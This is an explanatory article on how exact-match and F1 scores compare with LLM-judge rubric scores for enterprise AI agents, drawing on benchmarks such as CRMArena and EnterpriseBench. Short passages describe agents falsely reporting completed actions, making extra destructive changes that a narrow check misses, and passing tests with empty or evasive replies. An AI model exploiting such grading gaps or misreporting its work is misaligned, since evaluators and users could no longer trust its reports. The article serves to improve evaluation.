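# Agreement between exact-match F1 and LLM-judge scores for AI agents on enterprise tasks

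## What the two kinds of score measure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it look things up and take actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, update sales records, route support requests and write reports. Before a company relies on an agent, it usually scores the agent on a set of test tasks. Two automatic scoring methods are common. A program can compare the agent's answer with a known correct answer, or a second language model can read the agent's answer and grade it. The two methods often give the same agent different scores, and they sometimes rank competing agents differently.

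Suppose a support worker asks, "Which of my urgent tickets are still open?" The correct answer is tickets 4101, 4127 and 4198. One agent replies with a bare list, "4101, 4127", which leaves out ticket 4198. Another writes a short paragraph that includes all three: "Three urgent tickets are open. They are 4101 (failed payment), 4127 (locked account) and 4198 (missing invoice)." The worker could act on this second answer straight away.

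Token F1, a widely used word-overlap score, nevertheless gives the bare list a higher score than the paragraph. The score rises when an answer contains the words of the correct answer and falls when it contains other words. The bare list has two correct words and is missing one, so it scores 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paragraph has all three ticket numbers, but its other fourteen words lower its score to 0.30. A language model told to check that the reply names every open urgent ticket, and no others, would most likely pass the paragraph and fail the list. Token F1 is designed to measure how closely the wording matches a short key, not whether the worker got a usable answer.

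An *agent system* is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the score belongs to the whole system. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test of agents that handle customer records, gives the practical reason that the same model can behave differently with a different set of tools. A *reference answer* is the answer or end state that the evaluators have recorded as correct, here the three ticket numbers. A *deterministic check* is any score that a program computes by fixed rules, such as word overlap or a test that looks up a record in a database. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades another system's output, usually against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria that often describe what earns each score.

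### What an agent hands back

The choice of score depends first on the kind of output. A deterministic check works well for the simplest kind, a short fact such as a queue number or last quarter's revenue. One such check, exact match, gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer after light tidying, and 0 otherwise. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 19 sales and service tasks, uses exact match wherever a task calls for a specific record or queue ID.

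String matching can mark a correct answer wrong when the answer can be written in more than one form. Anthropic describes a case from CORE-Bench, which tests scientific computing rather than office work, in which the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave Claude Opus 4.5 less restrictive software to work in, its score rose from 42% to 95%. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that string matching allow for equivalent expressions and redundant words.

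A list of records, such as the open tickets, is a little harder to score. Finding two tickets out of three is better than finding none, so the score should give partial credit, and it should count whole ticket numbers instead of words. The scorer must first find those numbers in the reply. In Huang and colleagues' multi-turn conversations, the answer may sit inside a full sentence, so they used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the IDs before comparing them. The score therefore depends partly on GPT-4o's output, even though the comparison itself follows fixed rules.

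For many workplace tasks, the output is a changed database, and the agent's reply hardly matters. If an agent says it has booked a flight, an evaluator needs to check that the reservation exists. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) ran agents on 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and compared the database before and after each task to check for the expected change. An agent failed if it also made any other substantive change, such as deleting a second file along with the right one.

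A judge that reads only the reply cannot detect wrong actions or records. Banerjee and colleagues found that, for four agent systems on 555 tasks, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points compared with also requiring the right actions and records. In one case, an agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply and actions both passed, and only the check on the records caught the error, a loyalty balance of 310 instead of 155. The comparison did not include F1, but an F1 score on that reply would also have missed the duplicate checkout.

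State checks can also give wrong results. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

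The last kind of output is a free-form document, such as a market summary, a reply to an angry customer or a handover note. Many different texts would be acceptable, so no single reference answer exists. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which describes an assistant for staff at a scientific facility, calls a word-for-word match of such long answers uninformative. Its F1 score compares the short reference answer only with the best-matching stretch of the reply. RAND, a research institute, concludes that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks that need a rubric. It also finds that existing LLM judges are biased and align poorly with experts, particularly in specialised fields. An LLM judge is therefore often the only affordable way to score documents, even though its scores may be unreliable.

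Even a document has parts that a program can check. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models follow several instructions at once, used programs to check word counts and required phrases, and judges to assess matters like tone and audience. In the half of the test that relies on rubrics, programs could check 2,044 of the 10,003 requirements. Workplace tasks are often mixed in the same way. For a refund request, Anthropic's sample design checks the database to confirm that the refund was processed and uses a judge to assess the quality of the message to the customer.

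### Three meanings of "exact-match F1"

People use the phrase "exact-match F1" loosely for three different scores. One is exact match itself, which is all or nothing. Another is token F1, which counts shared words. The third is item F1, which does the same calculation over whole items, such as ticket numbers or database fields, and counts an item only if it matches exactly. On the ticket question they come out like this:

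| Score | Bare list, one ticket missing | Complete paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole reply | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Item F1 on the ticket numbers | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Likely verdict of a judge that requires a complete list | Fail | Pass |

Item F1 ranks the two replies in the same order as the judge, while token F1 reverses that order. A reported disagreement between F1 and the judge may therefore disappear if evaluators compute F1 over tickets instead of words. Readers cannot tell whether the disagreement reflects the agents' performance unless they know which F1 the evaluators used.

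People probably treat exact match and F1 as one measure because the two scores are the same on very short answers. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a study of tool-using agents on general question-answering tests, reports no separate F1 for yes/no, numeric and multiple-choice questions because it coincides with exact match there. The scores can differ when an answer has several parts. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which studies communication systems rather than agents, uses the example "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow." A system that recovers the booking and the destination but misses the date scores 0 for the request as a whole. If the destination and date are counted as separate items, its F1 is 0.67. If the reference answer to a question is "Montreal", the reply "to Montreal city" scores 0 on exact match and 0.50 on token F1.

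One benchmark can also combine several of these scores. Huang and colleagues used exact match for record IDs and token F1 for questions about a company's knowledge articles, then averaged across tasks. Their headline result was that the best agents of 2025 succeeded about 58% of the time on single-turn tasks. Because that figure combines a share of right answers with an average amount of word overlap, it is not exactly the share of tasks done correctly.

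One test in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has 50 questions about customer records. An LLM judge scores the record IDs that a reply cites by their "F1-style overlap" with the correct set. A judge also decides whether the reply gives the correct value, even where the rule is exact match. Comparing this F1 with a judge's score would mean comparing one judge with another. A report therefore has to state what the F1 counts (whole answers, words or items) and whether a program or a language model does the counting.

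### Level, verdict and order

Agreement between F1 and a judge can mean three things. They agree on the *level* if both give an agent system roughly the same score, such as 70%. They agree on the *verdict* if the same answers pass and fail under both. They agree on the *order* if the same agent system comes out on top under both. To compare verdicts, the evaluators also have to choose a pass mark, because an F1 of 0.80 is neither a pass nor a fail without one.

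If two scores give the same verdict on every answer, they also give the same pass rates and rank systems in the same order. Equal pass rates do not guarantee similar verdicts, since two scores can each pass 70 answers out of 100 and still disagree about 60 of them. High agreement on verdicts does not guarantee the same ranking either. Suppose F1, with a pass mark, passes 80 of system X's 100 answers and 78 of system Y's. A judge gives the same verdicts, except that it passes three of Y's answers that F1 failed, which raises Y's total to 81. The two scores agree on 197 of 200 answers, but F1 ranks X first and the judge ranks Y first.

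A score can also be too strict and still rank systems correctly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares several automatic scores with human marking of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One score came from a check that passes any reply containing a reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human ones only moderately, at 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. But its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Some LLM judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers, yet gave models scores that differed from the human scores by over 10 points.

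The 0.99 correlation may be a poor guide to choosing an enterprise agent. The questions were trivia, the check was not F1, and the models ranged from small Llama-2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, so most of them were easy to tell apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper about search systems, warns that adding more varied systems can inflate this kind of correlation even when a judge cannot separate the top ones. Buyers usually care about the top systems, and their scores can be close. In the Salesforce test by Banerjee and colleagues, the top eight of sixteen agent systems scored within 2.88 points of one another, and three had the same score.

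Changing the judge can raise or lower scores even when the responses stay the same. Xu and colleagues had three judges grade identical responses from 14 models, and the choice of judge shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the ranking. In *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, three judges gave average scores from 5.37 to 6.38 but ranked nine models in nearly the same order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that the ranking depended much more on the judge. They had five judges choose between pairs of chatbot replies on which users had already voted, and the correlation with the users' ranking of nine systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across judges. These judges picked the better of two replies without a rubric of separate requirements, which may explain part of the difference from the other two studies. None of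 the three studies tested F1, but their results show that a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

Few studies directly compare F1 with a judge on workplace questions. The study of the scientific-facility assistant comes close. It reports that token F1 and exact match rose and fell with a score based on meaning but understated the true rate of correct answers. However, language models produced both the short reference answers and the judge's verdicts in that study, so the two kinds of score were less independent than they look.

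The kind of agreement that matters depends on the reader. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists, business decision-makers and technical integrators among the people who use evaluation reports. A team choosing between two vendors needs only the order of those two to be right. A manager deciding whether an agent may close tickets unsupervised needs the level of the score to be right, because the manager needs to know how often the agent will go wrong. A developer who plans to read the failed answers and fix their causes needs the individual verdicts to be right. Benchmark authors have the hardest task, since all of these people may use the same published number. Salesforce's *Evaluate LLM Agents for Enterprise Applications with CRMArena-Pro* offers its benchmark to companies as a way to measure "agent readiness",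 which depends on the level, but readers who see a table of competing models may look at the order.

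## Scoring agent answers with exact match and F1

Exact match and token F1 come from reading comprehension tests. In 2016, Rajpurkar et al. published SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a short stretch of the passage, so a model can copy it word for word. An agent answering a colleague writes its own sentences, so evaluators who apply the SQuAD scores to agents must first extract the answer from the reply. They then normalise it, compare it with one or more reference answers, and average the results over all tasks.

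### From reply to score

An answer is easiest to extract when the agent marks it. In *CRMArena*, the predecessor of CRMArena-Pro, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) had most of their agents finish each task with a "submit" command followed by the answer. When an agent replies in ordinary conversation, evaluators need a pattern-matching rule or a second language model to extract the answer.

Normalisation removes differences that should not matter. The official SQuAD script, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, drops "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. This makes "The Billing Queue." and "billing queue" the same string.

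Exact match then takes a single comparison of the two normalised strings. For token F1, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, set out the standard calculation:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in both texts. The last line simplifies to a form that is easier to work out by hand:

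F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the reference answer)

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" scores 1.00. The reply "The country is Sweden" shares one of its four words with the reference, so its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.40. The paper also gives 0.40, which is correct only if the scorer keeps "the". The SQuAD rules remove "the", which leaves three words and raises the F1 to 0.50. The longer reply's exact match is 0 with or without "the", but two teams can report different token F1 scores for identical answers.

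The scoring rules remove only English articles, according to the documentation of micm-nlp's *micm_nlp.evals.metrics.string_f1.string_f1*, a Python scoring function, so scores in other languages are not comparable with published English ones. "The country is Sweden" scores 0.50, but its German translation, "Das Land ist Schweden", scores 0.40 because it keeps its article. A company that tests one agent in both languages would see a gap caused by the scoring rules, not the agent.

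Item F1 uses the same formula with whole items in place of words:

item F1 = 2 × correct items ÷ (items returned + items in the reference answer)

Suppose the overdue invoices are INV-204, INV-207, INV-211 and INV-219, and an agent returns INV-204, INV-207, INV-211 and INV-230. It missed INV-219 and wrongly included INV-230. Three items are correct, so item F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75, while exact match on the whole list is 0. F1 penalizes the missing invoice and the extra one equally, but the extra one may be the worse mistake if the agent is about to pay everything on the list. When no invoices are overdue and the agent correctly returns none, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, so the evaluators have to decide in advance to score this case as 1.

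When a question has several acceptable answers, PyTerrier, a Python toolkit for search experiments, compares the reply with each reference answer and keeps the highest exact-match score. AllenNLP's *squad*, which reuses functions from the official SQuAD 2.0 script, can do the same with any score.

The last step is to combine results across tasks, which can be done in two ways with item F1. Suppose one task has a single invoice, which the agent gets wrong, and another has 99 invoices, which it gets right. Averaging the two task scores gives 0.50, while pooling all the invoices before calculating F1 gives 0.99. Averaging by task makes more sense when each task is a separate request from a colleague, but evaluators have to report which method they used.

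### Where the scores go wrong

The replies below are invented, but the scores follow from the SQuAD rules.

| Problem | Reference answer | Reply | Is the reply right? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Customers pay for return shipping | The buyer covers postage on returns | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| Extra explanation | Net 45 | Net 45, up from Net 30 under the March amendment | Yes | 0 | 0.36 |
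| Wrong number | The discount is 15 percent | The discount is 50 percent | No | 0 | 0.75 |
| Added "not" | Order 5521 is eligible for a refund | Order 5521 is not eligible for a refund | No | 0 | 0.92 |
| Incomplete reference | Dana Ortiz | Priya Nair (who may also approve the quote) | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| Date format | 2026-05-07 | 7 May 2026 | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| List format | 4101, 4127, 4198 | 4101,4127,4198 | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
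| Lost decimal point | $1,550 | $15.50 | No | 1 | 1.00 |

(For the incomplete reference, the reply is only the name.)

Extra words lower F1 most when the reference answer is short. If a reply contains all *m* words of the reference answer and *k* others, its F1 is 2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *k*). Three extra words reduce the score to 0.40 when the reference answer is one word long, but only to 0.93 when it is twenty words long. Many workplace questions have one-word answers, such as a queue name or an invoice number, so an agent that adds a polite sentence to the answer loses most of its score.

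Long reference answers have the opposite weakness, because a reply can get the decisive word wrong and still match nearly everything else. Wu and colleagues give an example of both weaknesses. The question asks when Caroline went to a support group, and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". The wrong answer "8 May 2023" scores 0.67. A full sentence with the correct date scores 0.375, because their calculation counts the comma and the full stop as words. Under the SQuAD rules, the sentence would score 0.46, still well below the wrong date.

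Exact match gives no credit for a wrong date or an added "not", but it can accept other wrong answers, as the last row of the table shows. The SQuAD script deletes punctuation without putting a space in its place, so "$1,550" and "$15.50" both become "1550". The same rule makes a loss of "-5%" match a gain of "5%". It also joins a list without spaces into one number, which is why a perfect list of tickets scores 0. These rules were harmless for most Wikipedia questions, but they will often affect the scores of an agent that reports amounts and record numbers.

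An incomplete reference answer is the hardest of these problems to notice, because it produces the same score as an ordinary mistake. Sometimes the evaluators recorded only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the answer depends on a rule the agent has not seen. In *AppSci-Bench*, which reuses CRMArena's records, the correct answer can depend on how the company defines a date window or breaks a tie, and the agent has to get these rules from a simulated customer. An agent that applies another sensible rule without asking scores 0, which is fair only if the evaluators meant to test whether it asks.

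### When answer style changes the ranking

Chen and colleagues measured how much answer style alone can change F1. They gave GPT-4o mini the full conversation from LoCoMo, a test with questions about long personal conversations, and changed only the prompt that told the model how to answer. F1 was 18.7 with a prompt from another memory paper, 36.1 with the prompt from the LoCoMo paper, and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers.

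They attribute the 34-point difference entirely to wordiness. That is probably too strong, since they report only F1 for the three prompts and a prompt can also change how many answers are right. Still, a large effect from wordiness is unsurprising given the F1 formula. Wu and colleagues tested twelve memory systems (software that stores earlier conversations and finds the relevant parts later) on LoCoMo, and for six of them also reported F1 for the answers as written. The best and worst of those six were only 9 points apart. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but changing the prompt seems able to shift F1 by more than the differences between systems that evaluators are trying to measure.

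If all the systems are equally wordy, their order by F1 may not change. Suppose agent system X answers 80% of questions correctly and system Y answers 60%. A wrong answer scores 0, while a correct one scores 1.00 as a bare fact and 0.40 as a full sentence. If both systems reply with bare facts, X leads by 0.80 to 0.60. If both write sentences, X still leads, by 0.32 to 0.24, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so random variation can hide it more easily. If X writes sentences and Y gives bare facts, Y leads by 0.60 to 0.32.

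In this simple model, a system's F1 is its share of correct answers multiplied by the average F1 of a correct answer. X is 1.33 times as accurate as Y, but Y's correct answers score 2.5 times as high on average, so Y has the higher F1. In practice, wrong answers often get some credit, which changes the figures but not the reasoning. Two vendors' agents are quite likely to differ in this way, because one vendor may have tuned its agent to write to customers and the other to fill in fields.

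Wu and colleagues tried to remove such differences. The memory systems came with different answering prompts, so they had a language model shorten every answer before they calculated F1. They told it to keep only the part that answers the question and make it as short as possible. The table shows the six systems for which they report F1 both before and after this step. The last column shows scores from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which decided whether each answer agreed in meaning with the reference answer.

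| Memory system | F1 before shortening | F1 after shortening | Change | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 | +6.96 | 77.84% |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 | +1.64 | 64.35% |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 | +3.17 | 72.85% |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 | +3.15 | 62.86% |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 | +4.82 | 66.62% |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 | +0.72 | 52.21% |

The order changed slightly after the shortening. MemTree moved ahead of MemoryOS, and LightMem moved ahead of Mem0. The systems in each swap were close together either before or after the shortening, so both swaps could easily reverse in another run. Zep's larger lead matters more to someone choosing a system. Zep was first both times, but its lead over second place grew from 0.21 points, practically a tie, to 4.36.

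Shortening the answers also brought F1 closer to the judge. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six systems, F1 and the judge ranked three in opposite orders before shortening and only one, MemoryOS and LightMem, afterwards. (MemTree's judge score contains an error, because it is higher than all four of the category scores it averages. Recalculating it from those scores gives about 67%, which still puts MemTree second.) Answer style therefore probably caused two of the three rank reversals in this test. The test used F1 itself, but its questions are about people's private lives, and nobody has shown that answer style would cause the same share of reversals on workplace tasks.

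### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to tell every agent how to format its answer. Many questions in CRMArena-Pro include an instruction such as "Return only the Id of the agent." This removes most differences in style and needs no extra software. However, an agent that finds the right record but adds a friendly sentence may fail, so the score partly measures how well the agent follows a format. The evaluators are also testing behaviour that the company may not want, because an agent that will write to customers should not reply with a bare record number.

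With an extraction step, the agents can write as they normally would. The step requires one more model call per answer, and the extractor's mistakes can lower or raise the agent's score. The shortening model in Wu and colleagues' study is given both the question and the answer, so it could turn a muddled reply into a clearer answer than the agent gave.

CRMArena-Pro shows how an extractor's instructions can affect scores. Huang and colleagues instructed theirs to list every ID of the requested type in the agent's final reply, and to return "None" if there were none. If an agent named the right employee and then mentioned the runner-up, the extractor would return two IDs, and exact match against one ID would fail. The "None" rule can also raise a weak agent's score. Some questions ask which policy a case violates, and the correct answer is "None" if there is no violation. If an agent replies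 that it needs more information, the extractor also returns "None", and the agent passes without having checked anything. Evaluators can catch such errors by reading a sample of extractions for each agent system, since an extractor may handle one system's style better than another's.

Adding reference answers helps with paraphrases and with questions that have several valid answers. Ideally, someone who knows the company's rules writes them, but the list will rarely be complete. Because the scorer keeps the highest score, an added reference can raise the score of a right or wrong answer but never lower it. For example, more references would not lower the 0.92 for "Order 5521 is not eligible for a refund".

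Typed comparison is usually the best fix for numbers, amounts and dates. The program converts both answers to the right type before comparing them, so "7 May 2026" matches "2026-05-07" and "$15.50" no longer matches "$1,550". With a tolerance for rounding, it would also have accepted the "96.12" that a CORE-Bench grader rejected. However, evaluators have to set rules for each field, such as whether 03/04/2026 is in March or April, whether an amount includes tax, and how much rounding to allow. A wrong decision affects the scores of every agent that follows the other convention.

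None of these repairs helps much when an agent explains a policy in its own words. A program can check the notice period and the fee in such an answer, but it cannot easily check whether the explanation is correct.

### Which CRMArena tasks use F1

The two CRMArena benchmarks use exact match far more than F1. The original has nine customer-service tasks with 130 questions each. Huang and colleagues score eight of the tasks by exact match, including assigning a case to an employee, finding the month with the most cases and spotting a policy violation. In five of those eight, 30% of the questions have no valid answer, and the agent should return "None". The remaining task, answering questions from the company's knowledge articles, uses F1. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

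CRMArena-Pro divides its tasks on the same principle, but the paper names only knowledge question answering as an F1 task. Readers have to check the released code to learn which score applies to the other text tasks, such as finding insights in sales calls.

On the F1 task in the original CRMArena, GPT-4o mini scored higher than the larger GPT-4o under all three kinds of agent software (43.1 to 29.3, 52.8 to 50.2 and 39.7 to 30.4), although GPT-4o had the higher overall score each time, once by 35 points. GPT-4o's F1 also ranged from 29.3 to 50.2 depending on the software. The smaller model may have been better at using the articles, or its answers may have been closer in length to the reference answers. F1 alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the prompt experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that differences of this size can come from style.

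F1 also limited how Huang and colleagues could measure consistency. They repeated the tasks ten times to estimate how often an agent would succeed on every attempt, but left out the knowledge questions because F1 gives a graded score rather than a success or failure.

One F1 task out of nine can change the order of two systems. With ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, DeepSeek-R1 scored 35.1 overall and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 34.3. On the eight exact-match tasks alone, Claude leads with an average of 32.9 to DeepSeek-R1's 31.8. DeepSeek-R1 leads overall because its F1 on the knowledge questions was 61.2, against 45.0 for Claude. A buyer would have to read the answers to tell whether DeepSeek-R1's were better.

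## Scoring agent answers with a rubric and a judge model

A person could read DeepSeek-R1's and Claude's answers to the knowledge questions and tell which were better, but few evaluators have time to read thousands of answers, so many use an LLM judge. They write a rubric, choose a scale and what information to give the judge, extract the verdict from each response, and combine the verdicts into a score. Two teams using the same judge model can get different scores because they can make different choices at each step.

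### Writing the rubric

LlamaIndex's *Prometheus-2 Cookbook*, a guide to grading answers with a popular software library, contains a complete judge prompt. The judge receives a question, an answer to grade, a reference answer that would earn 5, and a rubric that amounts to this:

| Score | Description of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant to both the question and the reference answer |
| 2 | In line with the reference answer but irrelevant to the question |
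| 3 | Relevant, but with mistakes |
| 4 | Relevant, with the same figures as the reference answer, but less concise |
| 5 | Relevant and fully correct |

If a case belongs in the billing queue and an agent answers "the refunds queue", the answer is relevant but completely wrong, so it earns a 3, the middle of the scale. A long policy summary with one wrong date also earns a 3. Scores of 4 and 5 differ mainly in concision, so a correct answer written as a full sentence can lose a point for its extra words, which also lower its token F1.

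The prompt also tells the judge to ignore anything in the reference answer that is missing from the agent's answer. This makes the judge lenient towards incomplete lists. In the earlier ticket example, the bare list "4101, 4127" could earn a 5 because it contains no wrong ticket and the missing ticket 4198 does not count against it.

Judges do not always follow their instructions, either. In a demonstration by LlamaIndex, the judge gave a 4 to an answer about a writer's first computer because it left out details such as the writer's age. The judge was instructed to ignore omissions, and the rubric gives a 4 for wordiness. LlamaIndex's guide attributes the score to wordiness, although the judge's stated reason was too little detail. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but evaluators who look only at the scores would miss it.

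For workplace tasks, it is probably better to write separate requirements for each task, such as "names all three open urgent tickets and no others". This takes longer than reusing one general rubric, but it leaves the judge less to interpret, and a colleague can check whether the requirements are right.

### Choosing what the judge sees

A judge model can check an agent's answer against a reference answer if it has one. Otherwise it has to work out the correct answer itself, which may be as hard as the original task.

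Some evaluators instead give the judge the documents that the agent retrieved. LlamaIndex has a separate prompt for this, with which the judge checks whether the documents support the answer. This check catches invented facts, but an agent would still pass if it opened the wrong customer's record and reported it accurately.

The judge can also read the whole conversation. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 423 business cases adapted from consulting interviews. The agent must question a simulated interviewer to get the facts before making a recommendation. The judge then grades the dialogue on structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. The overall score is the average of these four grades, so an agent can make up for poor quantitative reasoning by communicating well.

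A transcript is useful for assessing how the agent worked. For tasks that change records, the judge also needs the tool outputs or, better, the records themselves.

### Turning the judge's text into a score

A judge model can output a yes/no verdict, a score on a range such as 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers. Yes/no verdicts are the easiest to compare with exact match. A 1-to-5 scale can give partial credit, but someone then has to decide how each score counts toward the agent's success rate.

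A program has to extract the score from the judge's text. With the LlamaIndex prompt, the judge is supposed to write feedback, then the marker [RESULT], then a whole number. The program searches for a space, the marker, another space and a single digit, so it reads 4.5 as 4 and finds no score if the judge puts the marker on a new line or writes the digit in parentheses.

Evaluators have to decide what to do with these missing scores. Suppose a judge passes 60 of an agent's 100 answers, fails 30 and gives 10 verdicts that the program cannot read. The agent's success rate is 60% if evaluators count the unreadable verdicts as failures and 67% if they drop them. It is safer to run the judge again on those ten answers and report how many verdicts remain unreadable.

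The next choice is the pass mark. Suppose a judge scores agent system X's five answers 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, and system Y's five answers 5, 5, 3, 3 and 1.

| How the evaluators combine the scores | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers scoring 3 or more | 80% | 80% |
| Share scoring 4 or more | 60% | 40% |
| Share scoring 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Mean score | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mean divided by 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
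| Mean rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

X's success rate ranges from 20% to 80% depending on the pass mark, even though the judge's scores stay the same. X leads at a pass mark of 4, Y leads at 5, and they tie in the remaining rows.

The right pass mark depends on the rubric. Under the LlamaIndex rubric, a pass mark of 4 comes closest to separating right from wrong, because 3 would accept answers with mistakes and 5 would reject correct answers for being wordy. Averaging the scores gives the step from 3 to 4, which separates a mistaken answer from a correct one, the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, which mostly concerns length. Evaluators should set the pass mark before they see the results, so that they can't choose one that favours a particular system.

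### Prometheus 2 and general-purpose judges

The LlamaIndex guide is named after Prometheus 2, a judge model that Kim and colleagues released in 2024. At the time, many evaluators used GPT-4 as a judge, which was expensive and gave them little control over the model. Open judge models existed, but their scores often differed widely from human scores, and none could both grade single answers and compare pairs of answers.

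Prometheus 2 can grade one answer or compare two. To grade one answer, it takes the instruction, the answer, a reference answer and a rubric, and writes feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. Because the feedback comes first, the score can draw on it. To compare two answers, it takes both answers and a rubric, and ends its feedback with A or B to indicate the better one.

According to the software company deepset, the developers trained two versions of a model from the French company Mistral on open datasets, one to grade single answers and one to compare pairs. They then merged the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, into a single model that can do both. Merging works because both versions started from the same model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The developers did this with both Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

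In the original 2024 tests, Prometheus 2 agreed with people and with commercial judges more closely than any other open judge tested, on four benchmarks for scoring single answers and four for comparing pairs of answers. This does not mean that it graded as well as GPT-4. Part of the result is agreement with other models, which can share its mistakes.

A general model such as GPT-4 needs no special training to act as a judge. LlamaIndex has compared a Prometheus model with GPT-4 using the same prompts, so a judging prompt can be used with either kind of model. A team can keep its own copy of Prometheus 2 and rerun the same judge years later, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a commercial model. However, a large general model probably knows more about contracts, tax or code than a judge built on a small 2023 model.

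Recent studies have tended to use general models as judges. In the 2026 memory tests described earlier, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade agents built on DeepSeek and GLM models, and DeepSeek-V3 to grade agents built on GPT-4.1, so that no judge graded its own model family.

This precaution makes it harder to compare agents that run on different models. With a simple step-by-step reasoning method, the DeepSeek-V3 agent scored 7.12 on the consulting cases and the GPT-4.1 agent scored 7.15, but each score came from a different judge. The two agents may not be equally good, since one judge may be stricter. Comparisons between methods that use the same underlying model avoid this problem, but small gaps still mean little. Rewording the prompts changed scores by up to 0.12 points, and two of the methods run on GPT-4.1 were only 0.07 apart.

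### Fujitsu's EnterpriseBench

*Can LLMs Help You at Work?* (Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different benchmark that is also called EnterpriseBench. This one, from Fujitsu Research, has 500 tasks in a simulated company with employees, emails, chats, code, customer records and support tickets. Access rules limit what each employee can see. About 65% of the tasks ask for information, such as the IDs of an employee's urgent tickets. Another 30% involve creating, reading, updating or deleting records, and 5% are unanswerable, for example because the employee lacks permission.

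The tested agents used five models, two software frameworks (LangChain and DSPy) and four approaches to planning: no plan, step-by-step reasoning, ReAct, and a correct plan supplied by the researchers.

Vishwakarma and colleagues graded every task from 1 to 5 using what they call "Prometheus-2 with GPT-4 and Gemini-2.5 Pro". For tasks that change records, they first called a `read()` function to retrieve the relevant record, and the judge graded the output. If an agent falsely reports that it has created a code repository, `read()` finds no repository, and the judge can fail the answer. But the check covers only what `read()` retrieves, so an agent that created the repository and also deleted someone else's could still pass, which it could not do in Agent-Diff.

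"Prometheus-2 with GPT-4" is ambiguous, because Prometheus 2 is a separate model that does not run on GPT-4. The paper refers readers to the LlamaIndex guide, and its results table has one column for a "GPT-4 Evaluator" and one for a "Gemini-2.5 Pro Evaluator". The researchers most likely took only the prompt template from the guide and gave it to GPT-4 and Gemini. The paper does not print the judge prompt, so confirming this would require the evaluation code. If this reading is right, the published tests of Prometheus 2 are not evidence that these judges are accurate, because those tests evaluated a different model.

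The paper also does not explain how scores from 1 to 5 became the fractions in its results. The fractions cannot be means divided by 5, because that method never gives less than 0.20 and some agents scored 0.03. They could be pass rates, in which case 0.35 means that 175 of the 500 tasks passed, or means rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in which case 0.35 means an average grade of 2.4. The paper describes its results as accuracy and task completion, which suggests pass rates, but it gives no pass mark.

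### When two judges grade the same benchmark

These are the scores for agents that used LangChain and ReAct:

| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.13 |

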